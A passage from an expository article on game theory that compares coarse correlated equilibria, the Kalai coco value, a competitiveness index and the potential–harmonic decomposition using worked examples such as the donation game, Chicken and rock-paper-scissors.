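The converse also has a short proof if we allow coarse plans. We start from a completely mixed equilibrium and shift a little probability between cells of the table without changing any row or column total. Before the shift, every fixed action gives a player exactly the equilibrium payoff. This remains true afterward, because the payoff from deviating to a fixed action depends only on the opponent's totals. Any shift that raises one player's average payoff without lowering the other's therefore produces a coarse correlated equilibrium that improves on the original.

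Because the totals stay fixed, a shift affects the payoffs only through the interaction parts of A and B. If neither interaction part is zero, some shift helps both players unless one part is a negative multiple of the other. If exactly one is zero, some shift helps one player without hurting the other. The remaining games, in which the parts cancel at some positive weight g, form Moulin and Vial's class.

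In Chicken, the mixed equilibrium puts probability 4/9 on both drivers swerving, 2/9 on each one-sided outcome and 1/9 on a crash. Moving 1/9 from "both swerve" and 1/9 from the crash, and adding 1/9 to each one-sided outcome, produces the plan with an expected payoff of 5. In matching pennies, by contrast, any shift in probability towards matching coins raises the row player's expected payoff by as much as it lowers the column player's.

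The theorem is also specific to two-player games. In *Extreme Equilibria*, Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026) proved that in almost every game, an equilibrium in which three or more players randomise can be replaced by a correlated equilibrium with a higher total payoff. For example, three players with two actions each have 8 possible outcomes. The probabilities of these outcomes must meet 7 conditions: 6 to keep the players willing to follow their recommended actions, and 1 to make the probabilities add up to one. This leaves at least one direction in which to shift probability without giving anyone a reason to disobey. With two players there are 4 outcomes and 5 conditions, so counting doesn't guarantee that such a shift exists.

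### Games with several equilibria

The equilibria of a strategically zero-sum game can have different payoffs. For example, if donating in the donation game took nothing from the donor and still gave the other player 3, every pair of strategies would be an equilibrium. The completely mixed equilibrium in which both players toss a coin gives each player 1.5 on average, but the one in which both always donate gives each 3. The theorem needs an exception for games like this, which Moulin and Vial's abstract omits. Requiring the completely mixed equilibrium to be the only equilibrium is enough to make the theorem hold.

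Without that requirement, players can gain by moving to a different equilibrium, though still not by coordinating on anything else. Viossat shows in *The Geometry of Nash Equilibria and Correlated Equilibria* that every game in a class containing Moulin and Vial's has an equilibrium that gives both players their highest equilibrium payoff. Because equilibrium strategies in these games are interchangeable, each player's equilibrium payoff depends only on what the other player does. If the column player uses the strategy from the row player's best equilibrium, and the row player uses the strategy from the column player's best equilibrium, the result is an equilibrium that is best for both. In the costless donation game, this is the equilibrium in which both players always donate. The proof above implies that in a strategically zero-sum game, no coarse plan gives either player more than this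 equilibrium does.

### Agreeing to draw

Rock-paper-scissors with a bonus e for each player after a draw is not strategically zero-sum unless e is zero. When e is between 0 and 1, both players choose each action a third of the time in equilibrium. Wins and losses cancel and a third of the rounds are draws, so each player averages e/3.

Suppose instead that a mediator picks Rock, Paper or Scissors at random and gives both players the same instruction. Every round is then a draw, and each player gets e. A player who refuses the plan and always plays Rock faces each action a third of the time, and averages (e − 1 + 1)/3 = e/3. Both players therefore accept, and the plan gives them three times their equilibrium payoff, however small e is. With e = 0.05, each player's average rises from about 0.017 to 0.05. No joint behaviour can give a higher total payoff, because the total is never more than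 2e.

The plan isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play Rock knows that the opponent will play Rock too, and could get 1 instead of e by switching to Paper. No correlated equilibrium gives the players more than e/3 each. If we subtract e from every payoff, a draw gives 0, a win gives 1 − e and a loss gives −1 − e. Viossat shows that any symmetric game of this form, with positive payoffs for wins and negative payoffs for losses, has a unique correlated equilibrium, which here is for both players to choose uniformly and independently.

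Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg use the same always-matching plan in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where it pays 0, as the equilibrium does. Adding the bonus makes this coarse plan profitable. Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta (2014), in *Improving Nash by coarse correlation*, find similar cases in games with quadratic payoffs, including a standard model of a market with two competing firms and the voluntary provision of a public good. In these games, coarse plans can pay more than Nash equilibrium, but correlated equilibria cannot. The best coarse plan uses only two pairs of actions.

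Moulin and Vial's theorem therefore depends on its broad family of schemes. With correlated equilibria alone, the games without improvements would have included rock-paper-scissors with a draw bonus and many others. Many of them belong to Viossat's class of pre-tight games. Viossat calls an action coherent if the mediator sometimes recommends it under some correlated equilibrium. In a pre-tight game, whichever correlated equilibrium the mediator uses, a player who hears a recommendation would do just as well with any of their other coherent actions. Matching pennies is pre-tight, because a player told to show Heads would do equally well with Tails. Chicken is not, because a driver told to go straight strictly prefers to obey.

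In a two-player pre-tight game, the marginals of a correlated equilibrium are a Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs, so Aumann's kind of plan never gives the players more than they could get without it. The class includes every two-player game with the same best responses as a zero-sum game, and also some games without that property, such as the draw-bonus game. Viossat notes that in rock-paper-scissors games where losses are large enough relative to wins, players who continuously adjust towards a best response end up circling a triangle instead of settling at the equilibrium. They would settle in a game with the same best responses as a zero-sum game. Pre-tight games are also less fragile than strategically zero-sum ones, since for tables of any size, some pre-tight games stay pre-tight after any small enough change to their payoffs.

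### What learners converge to

Players can arrive at a coarse plan without a mediator by learning from repeated play, because their shared history coordinates their choices. A player's external regret is the gap between what the best single action would have earned against the opponent's past choices and what the player did earn. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average regret per round shrinks to zero. Let μ_ij be the share of past rounds in which the players chose row i and column j. A player has no regret exactly when that player would accept the plan μ, so when two no-regret learners play each other, μ approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

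If the game is strategically zero-sum, the proof above applies to this record, so each player's average strategy approaches an equilibrium strategy and average payoffs approach equilibrium payoffs. The play itself need not converge. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) points out that learners can cycle or behave chaotically even in zero-sum games.

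In other games the guarantee is much weaker. Bichler and colleagues warn that a coarse correlated equilibrium can have every player always using a strictly dominated action, meaning one that pays less than some other action whatever the opponent does. We can build an example from the draw-bonus game with e = 0.3 by adding a clumsy version of each action that works like the original but lowers its user's payoff by 0.1. Each clumsy action is strictly dominated by its original. But if both players always match using clumsy actions, each gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, while a player who switches to ordinary Rock averages 0.3/3 = 0.1. So this plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium too.

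The convergence result allows learners to reach a plan like that, or the plan of always drawing, but doesn't imply that they will. A stronger property rules out both plans. A learner has no *internal* regret if it also couldn't have gained by replacing one action with another every time it used the first. Play between such learners approaches the set of correlated equilibria, which in the draw-bonus game contains only independent, uniform play. Whether two learners could end up coordinating on draws therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as the payoff table.

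### Better outcomes that players would not stick to

All these results compare an equilibrium with plans that each player accepts out of self-interest. Other joint behaviour may still be better for both players. In the original donation game, the only coarse correlated equilibrium is for both to keep, even though both would do better if both donated.

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg consider a more powerful mediator, who can direct the other players to punish anyone who opts out. Such a mediator can sustain any plan that gives each player at least what they could guarantee against a hostile opponent. In the donation game a player can guarantee only 0, so mutual donation qualifies. But nonstrategic terms change what a player can guarantee. If we subtract 3 from a player's payoff whenever the other donates, keeping always yields 0 and donating always yields −1, so mutual donation no longer qualifies.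 Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that the coarse correlated equilibria are exactly the plans that pass this test in *every* strategically equivalent game. Coarse correlated equilibrium therefore leaves out the surplus from mutual donation for the same reason that Moulin and Vial's test does.

The donation game has no completely mixed equilibrium, but players can also improve on equilibrium in games that have one. In matching pennies with a bonus of 10 for the row player whenever the column player shows Heads, the only equilibrium gives the row player an average payoff of 5 and the column player 0, and no coarse plan gives either of them more. But suppose the row player can publicly commit to showing Tails 51% of the time. The column player wins when the coins differ, so Heads is now the best response, with an average payoff of 0.02. The row player averages 0.49 × 11 + 0.51 × 9 = 9.98, so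 both do better than in equilibrium. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2018) proves that outside degenerate cases, a player in a completely mixed equilibrium gains from the power to commit whenever their equilibrium strategy isn't maximin. The commitment is necessary here because a row player who expects Heads would otherwise show Heads.

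## What does splitting payoffs into their average and their difference show?

Players who can sign contracts and pay each other can reach outcomes that neither would stick to alone. What they can gain this way depends on the highest total payoff in the table, so the raw sum A + B, a poor guide to incentives, matters again. The simplest way to divide a game starts from that sum. In every cell, give both players the average of their two payoffs, and put whatever is left over into a second game:

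(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2)

The first game on the right is a common-interest game and the second is zero-sum. For the donation game, the split looks like this:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Common-interest part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both donate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Only the row player donates | −1, 3 | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| Only the column player donates | 3, −1 | 1, 1 | 2, −2 |
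| Neither donates | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A two-player game can be split into a common-interest game and a zero-sum game in only one way. If both players get C in the common-interest game and the row player gets Z in the zero-sum game, then the row player's total payoff is A = C + Z and the column player's is B = C − Z. Adding and subtracting these equations gives C = (A + B)/2 and Z = (A − B)/2.

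The two parts are also orthogonal. In any cell, the product of a player's payoffs in the two parts is CZ for one player and −CZ for the other, so the products sum to zero. As in Pythagoras's theorem, the squared payoffs of the two parts therefore add up to the squared payoffs of the original game. In the table above, the sums of squares are 12 and 16 for the two parts and 28 for the original game.

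The common-interest part is half the sum of the two players' raw payoffs, so a game is constant-sum exactly when this part is the same in every cell. With the split, we can therefore measure how much of a game lies in the sum and how much in the difference, instead of only checking whether the sum is constant.

### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, used the split to work out what two players should each get if they cooperate fully. Their example has two hot-dog sellers, who each choose between an airport, with demand for 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, with demand for 100. If they choose the same place they share its customers equally. The first seller earns $1 per hot dog and the second earns $2:

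| | Airport | Beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Airport** | 20, 40 | 40, 200 |
| **Beach** | 100, 80 | 50, 100 |

The beach is better for each seller whatever the other does, so without an agreement both go there and earn 50 and 100. They would earn 240 in total instead of 150 if the first seller went to the airport and the second to the beach, but the first would get only 40.

The common-interest part pays both sellers 30 and 120 in the top row and 90 and 75 in the bottom row. Its maximum is 120. In the zero-sum part, the first seller gets:

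| | Airport | Beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Airport** | −10 | −80 |
| **Beach** | 10 | −25 |

This is a contest over who comes out ahead, since each entry is half the first seller's lead over the second. The beach is again the better choice for both, so the contest is worth −25 to the first seller and 25 to the second. The cooperative–competitive value, or coco value, adds the two results:

(120, 120) + (−25, 25) = (95, 145)

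To reach it, the sellers go to different places as described, and the second pays the first $55. A payment of $80 would have made their incomes equal, but the second seller has the stronger position and so pays $25 less. Each ends up $45 better off than if they had both gone to the beach.

Neither seller can gain by refusing such a deal if the other would respond by playing the contest as well as possible. A seller who refuses gets the sum of their payoffs from the two parts. The first seller would get at most 120 from the common-interest part and at most −25 from the contest, so at most 95 in total.

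Kalai and Kalai prove that the coco value is the only rule with six properties:

- The players' values add up to the highest total they could achieve.
- Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs adds the same constant to that player's value.
- Losing an action never raises a player's value.
- A player who gets more than the opponent under every joint plan has a value at least as high as the opponent's.
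- Removing an action that merely duplicates a mixture of other actions changes nothing.
- Having less information never raises a player's value.

Only the last property concerns games with private information. In a version of the hot-dog game, the weather is equally likely to be sunny or cloudy, and demand at the beach is 200 if it is sunny and zero if it is cloudy. If neither seller knows the weather, the coco value is still (95, 145). If only the first seller knows it, that seller's value rises to 115 and the second's stays at 145.

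When both players know the payoffs, the uniqueness proof is short. Shift the payoffs so that the coco value is (0, 0). Then give the second player an extra action that pays both players 0, and restrict the first player to a strategy that is optimal in the zero-sum part. Neither change can raise the first player's value, and the highest possible total is still 0. The first player now always does at least as well as the second, so the fourth property (after a tiny shift, because it requires a strict lead) gives the first player at least half the total, which is 0. The first player's value in the original game was therefore also at least 0. The same argument applies to the second player, and since the two values add up to 0, both are 0.

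The fourth property limits what players can extract by threats. Suppose only the first player has a choice, and the possible payoffs are (2, 2) and (2, 0). The first player would lose nothing by carrying out a threat to choose the second outcome, and the coco value is (3, 1). If the second outcome instead gives the first player a large negative payoff, carrying out the threat would hurt the first player more than the second player, and the coco value is (2, 2).

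### When the coco value applies

Kalai and Kalai assume that there are two players, that money is worth the same to both, that they can make binding agreements, and that everyone can observe the payoffs afterwards. They present the value as a recommendation for an arbitrator, not as a description of how people behave.

The coco value can look odd even as a recommendation. Suppose one neighbour can water a lawn, which gives that neighbour 1 and the other 5, or leave it dry, which gives both 0. The coco value is (3, 3), so the other neighbour has to pay 2 for something the first would have done anyway. Kalai and Kalai defend this for a lawn that the two own together. They argue that if the neighbour who couldn't water benefited most, each would have a reason to break their own sprinkler. They concede that the payment seems unfair if the lawn belongs to the neighbour who waters it.

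The assumption about money matters most when comparing the coco value with Moulin and Vial's test. In matching pennies with the column player's payoffs tripled, no joint plan gives both players more than the 0 they average in equilibrium. But if they can make side payments, both can gain by always showing different sides. The row player then loses 1 and the column player wins 3, so a payment of 2 from the column player leaves each with 1, which is the coco value. A strictly competitive game can therefore still offer a joint gain if the players can transfer payoffs to each other.

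*Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) makes a similar point with the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue. They cannot achieve the game's coco value without side payments. In a symmetric game, the contest is worth 0 to both players, so each gets half the highest total payoff. This share is 2 in the donation game and e in rock-paper-scissors with a draw bonus of e. The players can reach these values without paying each other, by always donating in the first game and always drawing in the second.

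The split works for any number of players, with everyone receiving the average payoff in the common-interest part. But a zero-sum game with three or more players has no minimax value to add. Kohlberg and Neyman's *Cooperative strategic games* defines a value for any number of players that agrees with Kalai and Kalai's when there are two.

### The zero-sum share of the variation

Demuynck, Seel and Tran (2022), in *An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games*, use the same split to measure how competitive a game is. They first subtract each player's average payoff over all cells, so that a constant added to anyone's payoffs makes no difference. Call the results Ã and B̃. The index is the sum of the squared payoffs in the zero-sum part divided by the sum in the whole game:

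index = Σ(Ã − B̃)² / (2 Σ(Ã² + B̃²))

This measure is 1 for a constant-sum game and 0 for a game in which the players' payoffs differ only by a constant. An earlier version of the work, *Measuring Competitiveness and Cooperativeness* (2019), describes it as the share of variation in payoffs that the zero-sum part captures.

In the hot-dog game the average payoffs are 52.5 and 105. After subtracting them, the squared differences between the players' payoffs add up to 17,875 and the squared payoffs to 17,375, so the index is 17,875/34,750, or about 0.514. The online appendix by Demuynck and colleagues compares this game with two others:

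| Actions | Hot-dog game | Second game | Third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 20, 40 | 10, 60 | 350, −150 |
| A, B | 40, 200 | 95, 145 | −180, 420 |
| B, A | 100, 80 | 40, 90 | −220, 380 |
| B, B | 50, 100 | 15, 65 | 350, −150 |
| Coco value | 95, 145 | 95, 145 | 95, 145 |
| Index | 0.514 | 0 | 0.997 |

All three games have the same coco value because the best total is always 240 and the contest is always worth 25 to the column player. They differ in how hard it is to reach that value without a contract. In the second game, the column player gets 50 more than the row player in every cell, so both prefer (A, B) to any other cell and no payment is needed. In the third, the row player loses 180 at (A, B) and needs a payment of 275 to reach the coco value. Without that payment, the row player would switch to B and get 350.

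The coco value assumes that players can agree on side payments, while Demuynck and colleagues ask how difficult cooperation is when they can't. An index near 1 therefore doesn't imply that the possible joint gain is small. The third game's only equilibrium is mixed and gives the players about 75 and 125, a total of 200, so full cooperation would add 40, or a fifth. This game also passes Moulin and Vial's test with a weight of g = 1, although its index is slightly below 1.

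A middling index is harder to interpret because very different games can produce it. If both players' payoffs vary by the same amount, as in any symmetric game, the formula reduces to (1 − r)/2, where r is the correlation between the two players' payoffs across the cells. When each player's payoff depends only on their own action, r is 0 and the index is 0.5. The hot-dog game has almost the same index, even though each seller's choice greatly affects the other's payoff.

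### The index and behaviour in experiments

Demuynck and colleagues report that people behave more cooperatively in games with a lower index, across several well-known classes of games. The most direct independent test is Maggian and Spinola's *Spillover effects of cooperative behaviour when switching tasks* (2024), in which 240 people in Venice played two prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners. In both games, mutual defection paid each player 10, a lone defector got 30 and a lone cooperator got 0. Mutual cooperation paid each player 20 in one game, which gives an index of 0.9, and 29 in the other, which gives an index of about 0.7.

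Each participant started with one of the games and switched later, so the cleanest comparison uses only the first stage:

| Share of choices that were cooperative | Index 0.9 | Index 0.7 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 55% | 60% | 0.514 |
| First five rounds | 31% | 48% | 0.042 |
| All rounds of the first stage | 15% | 24% | 0.053 |

The difference was in the predicted direction, but it appeared only after people had some experience, and over the whole stage it narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Maggian and Spinola also calculated the index for three games from an older experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette. These games also differed only in the payoff for mutual cooperation. Their index values were 0.959, 0.863 and 0.710, and people cooperated significantly more in the game with 0.710 than in the one with 0.863.

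Neither experiment isolates the effect of the index, however. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation from 20 to 29 lowers the index, but it also cuts the gain from betraying a cooperator from 10 to 1 and nearly doubles what the pair gain by cooperating. A theory based on either of these gains would make the same prediction.

Data on many prisoner's dilemmas could help to distinguish between these explanations. In their appendix, Demuynck and colleagues report that the index has a correlation of 0.64 with the proportional loss from cooperating with a defector, −0.32 with the proportional gain from mutual cooperation, and almost no correlation (−0.01) with the temptation to betray a cooperator. These correlations relate the index to other features of the payoffs, not to how often people cooperated.

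In half of Maggian and Spinola's sessions, participants saw each game as two tables, one for the common-interest part and one for the zero-sum part. The zero-sum table was the same for both games: when one player cooperated and the other defected, 15 points passed from the cooperator to the defector. This presentation increased cooperation in the game with the higher index but not in the other. The index can't account for that effect, because it depends only on the payoffs, which were the same in either presentation.

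The evidence for contests comes from an experiment by Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith. Two players each divided 20 units between production and fighting over what they produced. A parameter r determined how much an advantage in fighting increased a player's share. Players put more units into fighting and earned less when r was 4 than when it was 1. The index calculated by Demuynck and colleagues fits this pattern, rising from 0.236 for r = 1 to 0.433 for r = 4.

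However, their calculation mistakenly subtracts an average payoff of 2.5. The average over all choices is 50, because each player has 10 units left for production on average, output is the product of the two amounts, and each player gets half of it on average. Subtracting 50 raises the two index values to about 0.40 and 0.62. Their order stays the same, so the comparison with the experiment still holds.

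The index is also below 1 in an ordinary contest for a prize. It is about 0.48 when each player's chance of winning is proportional to the cube of their bid and both lose what they bid. The players compete for the prize, but both would benefit if they both bid less.

In a public-goods game, N players each have one unit and choose how much to keep. Every unit that someone contributes pays α to each player, including the contributor. The index is then

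(N − 1) / ((αN − 1)² + N − 1)

With four players, the index is 0.89 at α = 0.4 and 0.43 at α = 0.75. This fits the usual experimental finding that people contribute more when α is higher. At α = 1/N, a contribution only moves money between players, and the index is 1. Below 1/N, the index falls as α falls. At α = 0, a contribution is wasted and no player affects any other, yet the index for four players is 0.75, lower than the 0.89 at α = 0.4, where contributing helps the group.

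### Two games with an index of 0.8

In a donation game with benefit b and cost c, the formula gives

(b + c)² / (2(b² + c²))

With b = 3 and c = 1, the zero-sum share of the variation in payoffs is 16/20, or 0.8, even though both players do better if both donate than if neither does. Most of the variation comes from who gives and who receives, where their interests are opposed.

Even when b is much larger than c, the index stays above 0.5. With b = 100 and c = 1, for example, it is 0.51. The index exceeds 0.5 in every prisoner's dilemma, because the gap between a lone defector's payoff and a lone cooperator's is the largest between any two payoffs in the table. A value above 0.5 is therefore a poor guide to how much two players could gain by cooperating.

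Matching pennies with the column player's payoffs tripled also has an index of 0.8, whereas ordinary matching pennies has an index of 1. We could remove this dependence on scale by first dividing each player's payoffs by their standard deviation, which would return the index of the tripled game to 1 and leave that of the donation game at 0.8. But if the sizes of the two players' payoffs can be meaningfully compared, as the coco value assumes, this adjustment discards real information.

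Another weakness is that every cell counts equally, even if sensible players would never reach it. Suppose the row player in ordinary matching pennies has a third action, Quit, which pays both players −10. Quitting is always worse for the row player than showing either side of the coin, so play should not change. But the index drops from 1 to 0.03, because most of the variation in payoffs is now between quitting and not quitting. The coco value is still (0, 0). In their appendix, Demuynck and colleagues give a general version of the index that allows different weights for different outcomes, but they use equal weights in their applications. Weighting cells by how often players reach them would solve the problem with Quit, but the index would then depend on behaviour as well as on the game.

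Nonstrategic terms also affect the index. In matching pennies, giving the row player a bonus of 10 whenever the column player shows Heads lowers the index from 1 to 0.54, even though the bonus doesn't change either player's incentives. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* avoids this by making the nonstrategic part a separate component, as does the potential–harmonic decomposition.

The problem is extreme in the donation game, because the whole benefit b is nonstrategic. If the cost of donating stays at 1, the index depends on what the recipient gets. It is 1 when the recipient gets 1, because donating is then a pure transfer, 0.5 when the recipient gets nothing, and 0 when the recipient also loses 1, because the two players' payoffs are then identical. Yet in all three games, each player gains exactly 1 by not donating, whatever the other does.

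## What does the potential–harmonic decomposition separate?

Candogan and colleagues first set aside nonstrategic terms, such as the benefit in the donation game. They ignore how high a player's payoff is and record only what the player would gain or lose by changing actions.

### Drawing a game as a flow

A game can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for every outcome and a line between any two outcomes that differ only in one player's action. A 2×2 table becomes a square. A 3×3 table becomes nine dots and 18 lines, because each player can move from any outcome to two others. Each line has a number showing how much the player who moves gains, and an arrow in the direction of the gain. Candogan and colleagues call the result a flow, as if the numbers were amounts of water moving through pipes. Two games have the same flow exactly when they differ only in nonstrategic terms.

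In matching pennies, the column player gains 2 by switching from Heads–Heads to Heads–Tails. The row player then gains 2 by switching to Tails, the column player gains 2 by switching back to Heads, and the row player gains 2 by also switching back to Heads. Arrows representing these four switches form a ring. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, all four arrows point from Donate to Keep and have size 1, the gain from switching.

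If mutual donation has a height of −1, each one-sided outcome 0 and mutual keeping 1, then every arrow in the donation game equals the rise in height from its start to its end. Heights with this property are called a potential function, and a game that has one is a potential game. Matching pennies has no potential function because its arrows add up to 8 around the ring, while changes in height around a closed loop must add up to 0.

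Most flows mix the two patterns. When we triple the column player's payoffs in matching pennies, the arrows still form a ring, but the column player's have size 6 and the row player's have size 2. Suppose we give the outcomes with matching coins a height of −1 and the others a height of 1:

| Move | Gain | Climb in height | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads–Heads to Heads–Tails | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Heads–Tails to Tails–Tails | 2 | −2 | 4 |
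| Tails–Tails to Tails–Heads | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Tails–Heads to Heads–Heads | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The remainder is an even circulation of 4 around the ring.

The remainder on each line is the gain minus the climb. For any game, the right heights minimise the sum of the squared remainders over all lines. At these heights, the total remainder flowing into each dot equals the total flowing out, because otherwise a small change in that dot's height would reduce the sum. A flow with this balance is called harmonic.

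The mathematics comes from the Helmholtz decomposition, which physicists use for vector fields. On a general network, it has a third part, made of circulations around triangles. In a game, the corners of a triangle are three outcomes that differ only in one player's action. If that player's payoffs there are u, v and w, the gains around the triangle are v − u, w − v and u − w. These add up to zero, so the third part is missing from every game.

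### The three components

A flow contains no information about the nonstrategic terms, so we have to choose them to turn it back into payoffs. Candogan and colleagues choose the version of the game in which each player's payoffs average zero over that player's own actions, whatever the opponents do. The averages they subtract are the nonstrategic component. The climbing flow then corresponds to exactly one game, the potential component, and the balanced flow to another, the harmonic component. This is the only way to write the original game as a sum of three components of these kinds.

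With two players who have h actions each, the formulas are short. First subtract from each entry of A the average of its column, and from each entry of B the average of its row. Then, using the new A and B, compute

S = (A + B)/2

D = (A − B)/2

G = (A11' − 11'B)/(2h)

The potential component is (S + G, S − G) and the harmonic component is (D − G, −D + G). As in the split into common-interest and zero-sum parts, S is the average of the payoff matrices A and B, and D is half their difference, (A − B)/2. The entry G_ij is half the difference between the average of row i in A and the average of column j in B.

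The correction G is easier to understand if we separate how good an action is on average from how much its value depends on the opponent. Let a_i be the average of row i in the new A, b_j the average of column j in the new B, and Ā and B̄ the interaction parts of the two matrices. Substituting these into the formulas gives:

| Component | Row player | Column player |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | a_i + (Ā_ij + B̄_ij)/2 | b_j + (Ā_ij + B̄_ij)/2 |
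| Harmonic | (Ā_ij − B̄_ij)/2 | (B̄_ij − Ā_ij)/2 |

The potential component contains each player's average preference for their own actions, plus what the interaction parts have in common. The harmonic component contains only the difference between the interaction parts, so it is zero when they are equal. A game passes Moulin and Vial's test when one interaction part is a negative multiple of the other or both are zero. In a 2×2 table, the interaction parts are equal when both players have the same value of d. This is true of every symmetric 2×2 game, so all such games are potential games, including Chicken and the symmetric prisoner's dilemma.

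The space of two-player games with h actions per player has 2h² dimensions, one for each payoff. The potential component accounts for h² − 1 of them, because a potential function assigns a number to each outcome and only the differences between those numbers matter. The nonstrategic component accounts for 2h, because each player's nonstrategic payoff depends only on which of h actions the opponent takes. The harmonic component accounts for the remaining (h − 1)². In a 3×3 game, the potential, nonstrategic and harmonic components have 8, 6 and 4 dimensions.

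If every payoff is an independent draw from the same distribution, the potential and harmonic components have expected sums of squares proportional to their dimensions. The potential component is then three times as large as the harmonic one when h = 2, but only slightly larger when h is large. Adding players shifts the balance much further toward the harmonic component. Ten players with two actions each have 1,023 potential dimensions, 4,097 harmonic and 5,120 nonstrategic. This fits simulations of random games by Bichler and colleagues, in which the potential share fell as they added players or actions.

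### What the components imply for equilibria

A potential game always has a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises. At the outcome with the highest potential, no player can raise the potential by changing action alone, so no player can gain. Players who take turns making improvements also reach a pure equilibrium, because each improvement raises the potential and the number of outcomes is finite.

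A harmonic game has no potential component. At each outcome, all the gains and losses that players could get by changing only their own action add up to zero. At a pure equilibrium no player can gain this way, so no player can lose either, and every player is indifferent between all their actions. This happens only if the payoffs coincide, so almost all harmonic games have no pure equilibrium.

Uniform play, in which players choose each of their actions equally often, is an equilibrium of every harmonic game. With two players, every row and column of the harmonic component averages zero, so all of a player's actions do equally well against a uniform opponent. If the two players also have the same number of actions, uniform play is almost always the only correlated equilibrium, so a mediator who gives private instructions can't produce any other. This isn't true of larger groups. For harmonic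 games with four players and two actions each, Candogan and colleagues show that the set of correlated equilibria has at least seven dimensions and the set of Nash equilibria at most four.

The nonstrategic component does not affect where the equilibria are, but it can make them good or bad. For any cell of a two-player table, we can give the row player a bonus whenever the column player chooses that cell's column, and give the column player the same bonus whenever the row player chooses that cell's row. Both players get the bonus only in that cell, so a large enough bonus gives it the highest total payoff in the table without changing the equilibria.

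Candogan and colleagues also prove that changing only the nonstrategic component of a game can make its Pareto-optimal outcomes coincide with its pure equilibria. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome helps one player without hurting another. They state the result for every game, but it requires at least one pure equilibrium, because every finite game has a Pareto-optimal outcome. In the donation game, subtracting 3 from a player's payoff whenever the other donates is enough. Mutual keeping then gives each player 0, and any other outcome leaves someone worse off and nobody better off.

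### Generalised rock-paper-scissors

Candogan and colleagues work through a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the three kinds of victory can have different values. Paper beats rock for a stake of 3x, rock beats scissors for 3y, and scissors beats paper for 3z. The loser always pays the winner, so the game is zero-sum. Its components are:

| Component | Row player's payoff |
|---|---|
| Potential | y − x for playing Rock, x − z for Paper, z − y for Scissors |
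| Harmonic | ordinary rock-paper-scissors with a stake of x + y + z |
| Nonstrategic | x − y if the opponent plays Rock, z − x if Paper, y − z if Scissors |

The column player's payoffs follow the same pattern. If x, y and z are all 1/3, only the harmonic component remains, which is the ordinary game.

Now suppose that rock beats scissors for 3 and the other two wins are still worth 1, so that x = z = 1/3 and y = 1. In the potential component, a player gets 2/3 for Rock, 0 for Paper and −2/3 for Scissors, and the potential function is highest when both play Rock. Each number is the action's average payoff against an opponent who plays all three actions with equal probability. For Rock, that is (0 − 1 + 3)/3 = 2/3.

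In equilibrium, players choose Rock only a fifth of the time, Paper three fifths and Scissors a fifth, even though Rock has an advantage in the potential component. Against that mixture, Rock's advantage of 2/3 in the potential component is exactly offset by a loss of 2/3 in the harmonic component, where Rock often meets Paper. Both components affect the equilibrium, and it can't be found by solving them separately and combining the answers.

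### The donation game

In the donation game, the row player gets 2 or 3 when the column player donates, and −1 or 0 when the column player keeps. The averages are 2.5 and −0.5, and these are the nonstrategic component. Subtracting them leaves −0.5 for donating and 0.5 for keeping, whatever the other player does. The column player's payoffs are the same with the roles exchanged:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Potential component | Nonstrategic component |
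|---|---|---|---|
| Both donate | 2, 2 | −0.5, −0.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Only the row player donates | −1, 3 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| Only the column player donates | 3, −1 | 0.5, −0.5 | 2.5, −0.5 |
| Neither donates | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |

The effect of donating on a player's own payoff doesn't depend on what the other player does, so the harmonic component is zero and the donation game is a potential game. Its potential function is highest when neither player donates. For a general benefit b and cost c, the potential component gives a player −c/2 for donating and c/2 for keeping. The benefit b appears only in the nonstrategic component, so changing it doesn't affect the potential function.

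Candogan and colleagues describe the potential component as capturing interactions that amount to a common-interest game. This is accurate about incentives, because each player's gain from changing action equals the change in one shared function. But the players need not prefer outcomes where that function is higher. In the donation game, it is lowest when both players donate and highest when neither does, yet both players prefer the first outcome to the second. If the players' payoffs are instead split into an average and a difference, the common-interest part is highest when both donate.

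The next table compares the maximum of the potential function with the highest total reward in several games. The percentages are shares of the sum of squared payoffs.

| Game | Potential | Harmonic | Nonstrategic | Potential function peaks when | Total reward is highest when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 7% | 0% | 93% | both keep | both donate |
| Prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | 7% | 0% | 93% | both defect | both cooperate |
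| Chicken | 3% | 0% | 97% | one driver swerves | both drivers swerve |
| Matching pennies with a bonus of 10 | 0% | 4% | 96% | (it is constant) | the column player shows Heads |
| Tripled matching pennies | 20% | 80% | 0% | the coins differ | the coins differ |
| Rock-paper-scissors, draw bonus 0.05 | 0.1% | 99.9% | under 0.1% | the players draw | the players draw |

In the last game, the potential component comes entirely from the draw bonus, which both players would like to collect more often, yet it is the smallest nonzero potential component in the table. So neither the size of the component nor the location of its peak is a reliable sign that the players could gain together.

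Candogan and colleagues consider their decomposition more natural than the split into common-interest and zero-sum parts because nonstrategic terms don't affect its other two components. This is an advantage for predicting which outcome the players will reach, but calculating what they could earn together also requires the nonstrategic terms.

### Units, action counts and duplicates

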